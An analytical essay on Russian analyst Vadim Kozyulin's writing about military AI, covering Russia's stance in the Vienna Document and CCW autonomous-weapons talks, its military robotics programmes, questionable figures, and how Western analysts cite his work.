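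The Vienna Document still exists, but Russia no longer supplies data under it. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Moscow announced the decision in a letter of 16 January 2023. The document had already proved ineffective before the invasion of Ukraine. The UK government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* describes how other states used its risk-reduction procedures to ask about the Russian troop build-up. Russia skipped all the required meetings and maintained that one exercise was too small to require notification.

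In June 2025, V. V. Kravchenko (2025), a member of Russia's delegation in Vienna, gave an OSCE forum Russia's official reasons for withholding data. The first was that the information would inevitably reach states that were not meeting their own obligations. He complained, for instance, that the Czech Republic and Ukraine had not sent Russia their annual plans for military activities, and that France and Germany had not invited Russian observers to some of their activities. The second was that Russia's opponents had passed information about its military and civilian sites to a "third party", which used it for what he called terrorist strikes.

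This second reason is awkward for Kozyulin's proposal, whether or not the accusation is true. He wants states to reveal more about where they keep their combat drones, and those bases are obvious targets in a war. Transparency reassures a rival in peacetime partly because it gives the rival useful information.

Speaking as head of the same delegation, Zhdanova (2026) said in *Summing up the work of the Informal Working Group* that Russia does not reject arms control in principle. But she said new mechanisms would be possible only if the West abandoned its "current destructive course", and that any talks would have to deal with NATO's eastward expansion. She also refused in advance to recognise any understandings reached in smaller groups of states. She accused the Norwegian chair of moving topics into the wrong forum, including the modernisation of the Vienna Document, which Kozyulin was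 waiting for in 2019.

### The CCW talks and Russia's position

The CCW process has moved a little further. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) records that the expert group created in 2016 was still working under a mandate agreed in November 2023. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a final report that includes a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining LAWS, agreed by 128 countries. This is some progress on Nishida's test of definition, but not on verification.

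The CCW's review conference in November 2026 then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that it do so. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

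*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. He reports that the treaty's supporters weakened their text several times to satisfy Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, which had been removed by 3:30. The agreed text leaves the instrument's legal status open and requires consensus, so either country can still veto a binding protocol.

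Russia's conduct fits its established position, argued in the expert group, that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient for lethal autonomous weapon systems and that a new treaty is unnecessary. Russia also voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024.

Kozyulin's chapter is close to Russia's position on a ban, which he thought distant in 2019 and has since called impossible. But he saw an interim declaration as a step towards verification and legally binding obligations, while Russia, if Løvold's account is right, would not accept even the word "negotiate". He also wanted states to exchange data on unmanned combat aircraft and open their airbases to visitors. Russia still took part in the Vienna Document's exchanges when he proposed this, but it would now have to reverse its policy to carry it out.

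## What has Kozyulin written about Russia, and how have Western analysts used his work?

In his paper "Militarization of AI", Kozyulin describes Russia's own military AI. He names the Russian weapons and institutions that the chapter leaves out, and he is franker about Russia's weaknesses than readers of the chapter might expect. The paper is dated July 2019 but cites a presidential decree from that October, so someone updated it later.

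### From combat robots to AI

According to Kozyulin, the Russian military began to use the term "artificial intelligence" around 2017, having previously discussed much the same technology as robotics. That September, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and AI soon came up at every Defence Ministry conference. The military divides combat robots into three generations. First-generation robots follow a program or a remote operator and work only in orderly surroundings. Second-generation robots have sensors and can adapt to changes in their surroundings. Third-generation robots have an AI-based control system, and Kozyulin wrote in 2019 that they existed only as laboratory models.

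Russia's first large robotics programme began in 2000. Engineers built and tested mock-ups of ground robots, but full development never started and the research stopped. The ministry began another programme in September 2015, and the General Staff planned for about 30 per cent of Russian military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025. Anna Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, dates the target to 2014 and describes it as 30 per cent of "combat power", including partly and fully autonomous systems. The difference in definition matters because a remotely controlled tank needs no AI. Neither Kozyulin nor Nadibaidze explains how the ministry would measure the percentage, and counting every small drone would give a very different figure from counting only tanks and aircraft.

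Kozyulin lists five institutions behind the effort. A commission under Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, coordinated the work on robots. GUNID, a ministry department, ordered the robots, and a secretive robotics centre did research and testing. ERA, a military research campus, expected to have about 600 personnel by 2020. The fifth institution, the Advanced Research Foundation, was meant to develop key parts of the next generation of weapons. Nadibaidze writes that the government designed the foundation as a rival to DARPA, but that some observers think it mostly supports ideas developed elsewhere.

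His examples of weapons come mainly from Kalashnikov, the arms manufacturer. The company had designed a neural-network gun module that it said could find targets and make decisions without an operator. It also made the Soratnik, a ground vehicle with a machine gun and anti-tank missiles, and two loitering munitions, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

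Kozyulin mostly repeats the manufacturer's descriptions, which don't fit his own account of the three generations. A robot that chose its targets with a neural network would belong to the third generation, which he says had not left the laboratory. In his slides for an April 2026 seminar, he describes the Soratnik more modestly, as a vehicle for the "semi-autonomous" destruction of targets.

Kashin, the other Russian in Saalman's volume, gives a better idea of what Russian robots could do in combat. The Uran-9, a light unmanned tank, had trouble working with other troops because its operator couldn't see enough of its surroundings. Nadibaidze reports that most Russian unmanned vehicles were still in development at the start of 2022, and that people remotely operated the ones in service. Russia has since used the Lancet drone in Ukraine, so that part of Kozyulin's list was more than publicity,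 but this doesn't show how often the Lancet picks its own target.

### Enthusiasm and doubt in the Russian military

Kozyulin criticises people in Russia's defence industry for treating problems such as drone swarming as purely technical. He writes that rivalry with other countries gives the military "a reason to postpone moral considerations", which he thinks could intensify the arms race. He also says that Russian civil society pays little attention to human control over lethal autonomous weapons.

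Nadibaidze is less severe and finds some debate about ethics among Russian academics and officials. She quotes a director at Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, who said that an operator must be completely certain of the target before switching a weapon to full autonomy. This only partly answers Kozyulin, since a director can say this in an interview without the company's engineers changing how they work.

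Kozyulin also writes in the paper that there is "virtually no transfer" of knowledge and technology between the defence and civilian sectors, a criticism he quotes from the Russian government's 2016 science and technology strategy. Patents suggest a similar imbalance. According to figures that Nadibaidze cites, Russia had about 2 per cent of the world's robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, but 17 per cent of those for military robotics.

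Kozyulin also claims that the Russian military is "rather reluctant" to introduce AI. His evidence is the opinion of Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences. Burenok worries about design errors, physical damage and hostile software, and thinks it almost impossible to write algorithms that suit every combat situation. He would use AI in operations only to prepare information for a commander, who would then make the decision.

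Kashin says nearly the opposite, that the military is "even more enthusiastic" about AI than Russian civilians are. Yet he takes his list of the most likely military projects from an article that Burenok co-wrote. The list includes guard robots, training simulators, and software that models a battle and calculates the forces needed. The two accounts are compatible if Burenok welcomes AI that informs commanders but opposes AI that replaces them. Topychkanov's claim in SIPRI's first volume that Soviet and Russian automation never replaced the human is consistent with this reading. But the views of one academician are weak evidence of the whole military's attitude.

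It may also be hard to limit AI to informing decisions. Since 2014, Russia has had a National Defence Operations Centre in Moscow, which monitors open sources, simulates world events and prepares recommendations automatically. Kozyulin expects that as data accumulate and events speed up, governments with such centres will be tempted to let AI choose the response as well. This Russian example of strategic time pressure would have improved the SIPRI chapter, where the examples of AI in command are American.

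### Figures to use with care

Kozyulin writes that Russia spent 687 million rubles, or about $11 million, on military research and development in 2016, and compares this with $69 billion for the United States in 2019. The US figure is more than 6,000 times larger. He also quotes Putin's figures for total defence budgets, $48 billion for Russia and more than $700 billion for the United States, which differ by a factor of only about 15.

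Russia reported the 687 million rubles to the United Nations, and Kozyulin warns that it keeps some spending secret. He puts secret expenses in the draft federal budget for 2019 at 3 trillion rubles. Nadibaidze gives an estimate of $63 million for the Advanced Research Foundation's budget in 2021, nearly six times the supposed total for the whole country five years earlier. The figure is therefore better evidence of limited disclosure than of low spending. Kozyulin nevertheless used the figure again in the 2026 slides, in a table that puts Russia's military research budget below those of Turkey and Italy.

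A claim about air defence is also unreliable. In the Russia paper, Kozyulin cites research by two Russian military institutes that found air and missile defence twice as efficient when it worked with "early warning systems". In the SIPRI chapter, he attributes the same doubling to integration with electronic warfare (EW), which means jamming and similar attacks on an enemy's electronics. The chapter is probably right, because the article he cites in the Russia paper is about combining air defence with "EW battalions", and a translator could easily have taken EW to mean early warning. The passage in the Russia paper is therefore too doubtful to use as evidence that AI improves warning of a nuclear attack. It also isn't clear whether the improvement came from AI or just from combining the two kinds of unit.

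### Asymmetric weapons

Kozyulin doubts that a country that falls behind in military AI will accept its position. He describes a pattern in which an advanced power deploys a new weapon to make itself safer, and a rival that can't match it looks for a more destructive way to threaten that power. He calls this a "loser strategy". His two examples are a Russian ballistic missile that sits on the ocean floor and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone for attacking ports and coastal cities.

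Kozyulin writes that Poseidon has a warhead of up to 100 megatons. In Saalman's volume, Hwang and Kim put the maximum at 2 megatons and describe the 100-megaton figure as a claim from 2015. They cite a Russian news agency report from May 2018, so the lower figure was public more than a year before the date on Kozyulin's paper. Even a 2-megaton warhead would destroy a port, and his argument doesn't depend on the larger figure.

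Russia's Poseidon drone shows that a weaker rival may turn to exotic weapons, but not that a lag in AI caused it to. According to Hwang and Kim, Russian media first revealed the drone in November 2015, about two years before, by Kozyulin's account, the Russian military took up the term AI. Kashin explains such vehicles as a way to make up for American superiority at sea and to strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate. Kozyulin offers Poseidon as a precedent and admits that nobody can predict which AI technology would suit a future "loser strategy". Poseidon is also unmanned, so a country behind in AI may still rely on autonomy for its asymmetric response.

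Poseidon may not weaken strategic stability. Hwang and Kim report a range of 10,000 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it would need about 54 hours to travel its full range. A submarine could release it much closer to the target, but it is still a poor weapon for destroying missiles before an adversary can launch them. If it makes Russian retaliation more certain, it reduces the incentive for a first strike on Russia, which is stabilising by the 1990 definition.

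The arguments against the weapon concern other dangers. It gives rivals a reason to build more arms, which Kozyulin treats as a matter of arms race stability. Hwang and Kim also fear that an attacker could hardly control it after launch, and that its reactor would explode with the warhead and contaminate the sea for a very long time.

### Kozyulin's later views

In November 2019, PIR Center (2019) announced a Russian-language report by Kozyulin, "Military Aspects of AI: Threats and a New Arms Race". In the announcement he describes a "technological dictatorship", in which armed forces adopt new technologies because they exist. He expected strong AI and even "super-AI" fairly soon, and thought they might one day make strategic decisions. This view looks more accurate now than Boulanin's dismissal of general-purpose AI that same year. Kozyulin also warned that a country that fails to catch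 up risks falling behind forever. He thinks this fear drives states to asymmetric weapons.

Kozyulin's 2026 slides give a historical version of the idea. Before the First World War, railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans encouraged European general staffs to prepare for a short war that they would win by moving first. Kozyulin presents this as how Europe slid into war. It is a better analogy for strategic time pressure than the stock exchange, because it involves rival armies that each feared being late.

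He keeps the three threats from the SIPRI chapter, along with COMPASS and the trading robots, and adds newer problems such as AI agents that set their own goals, "hallucinations" and software that can't explain its conclusions. His view of autonomous weapons has changed more. In 2019 he reported other people's fears that these weapons would violate humanitarian law, but he now argues that they could comply with it better than humans do.

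His main example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He lists weapons that human rights organisations and others found had hit civilian sites, including heavy artillery, rocket launchers, cluster munitions and ballistic missiles. He then lists the drones used in the same war, which he calls prototypes of autonomous weapons. The comparison favours the drones, but Nadibaidze describes Azerbaijan's unmanned aircraft as remotely controlled. At most, the example suggests that precise weapons spare civilians better than rockets do. It doesn't show that a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, which Kozyulin proposes to achieve with image libraries and pattern recognition. According to PIR Center's summary of the seminar, another speaker, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one.

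Kozyulin gives four reasons why a ban is impossible: states don't trust each other, nobody can verify compliance, radio links have limits, and enemies can jam them. The last two reflect military need, because a drone that loses contact with its operator is useless unless it can act alone. Electronic warfare thus gives armies a reason to want autonomy even when they aren't short of time, but he does not discuss this in the SIPRI chapter.

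Kozyulin told the seminar that people now carry out commands issued by AI, and that only people can be responsible for killing with it. Both may be true, but he doesn't say which people are responsible. He mentions communications operators and IT specialists, who may not have been able to check the machine's choice of target. One of his slides covers Lavender, an Israeli program that he says scored almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. He adds that its rules allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one militant. If so, the people who set that limit are responsible for it. But the example also undermines his optimism about humanitarian law, because software will follow a rule that permits that many civilian deaths.

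Most of his conclusions are now close to Russia's official position. He accepts that human control may be indirect, leaves its form to each state, and considers the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the best forum. He still asks whether new binding rules are necessary, although his own slides include a Foreign Ministry statement that they are not. His conclusions describe ethics, human rights and human dignity as "taken into account, but not discussed". It is unclear whether he is describing the talks or recommending this. In 2019 he criticised the Russian military for putting off moral questions.

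### How other analysts have used his work

Saalman, who edited the SIPRI chapter, uses Kozyulin's work both as evidence of what Russians fear and as a source of ideas about arms control. She notes that many East Asian experts also see the American capabilities he worries about, such as fast and stealthy attack, as tipping the balance towards the United States. She compares his concern with Li Xiang's and with her own findings about China. She also groups him with Nishida, because both propose a range of measures, from sharing information to stricter controls.

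The footnotes to her concluding chapter cite his chapter seven times, sometimes loosely. She cites it for the claim that Chinese and Russian experts see a threat in US missile defence and in Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American project for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. Kozyulin discusses missile defence but never mentions Conventional Prompt Global Strike. She also cites him for the claim that Chinese and Russian experts want to adapt the idea of strategic stability to AI. He notes that newer versions of the concept exist, but he doesn't ask for a change.

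Spindel's claim that Kozyulin is hopeful that AI could relieve pressure on leaders is hard to support from the Russia paper. The closest the paper comes is in describing the limited role that Burenok would give to AI, which is Burenok's opinion.

The executive summary of SIPRI's final report, by Boulanin and colleagues, contains an argument similar to Kozyulin's about states that fear a rival's progress in AI. The summary names none of the project's contributors, so the similarity is not evidence that he influenced it.

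Nadibaidze, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, uses Kozyulin as a source on Russia. She cites four of his texts:

| Text | What she uses it for | His role |
|---|---|---|
| Article in the newspaper *Kommersant*, 2017 | Combat robots as a symbol of military revival, an export product and a challenge to American leadership | A Russian expert's view of Russia's motives |
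| Article with Albert Efimov in *Security Index*, 2016 | Many organisations take part in military innovation | Source of facts |
| The Russia paper | State-affiliated institutes employ most AI researchers | Source of facts |
| Article for the Valdai Discussion Club, 2021 | The Nagorno-Karabakh war strengthened Russian interest in drones | Supporting source, cited with a British institute's analysis |

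The *Kommersant* quotation is the most useful of these because it includes prestige and exports among the motives for building military robots. Kozyulin says little about either in the Russia paper, where the main motive he gives is fear of falling behind.

Nadibaidze miscites the Russia paper. Kozyulin wrote that state research institutes employ about 80 per cent of Russian researchers across all fields, and his source dates from January 2013. She applies the figure to AI researchers alone. She may be right that most of them work for the state, but his figure can't establish that, and it doesn't cover how AI research changed after 2013.

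She does not cite the SIPRI chapter. Of these analysts, only Saalman uses it, and she commissioned it for her own book. The group is too small to show how influential Kozyulin is, but it suggests that analysts interested in Russia turn to his other work, which is reasonable because the chapter contains little about the country.
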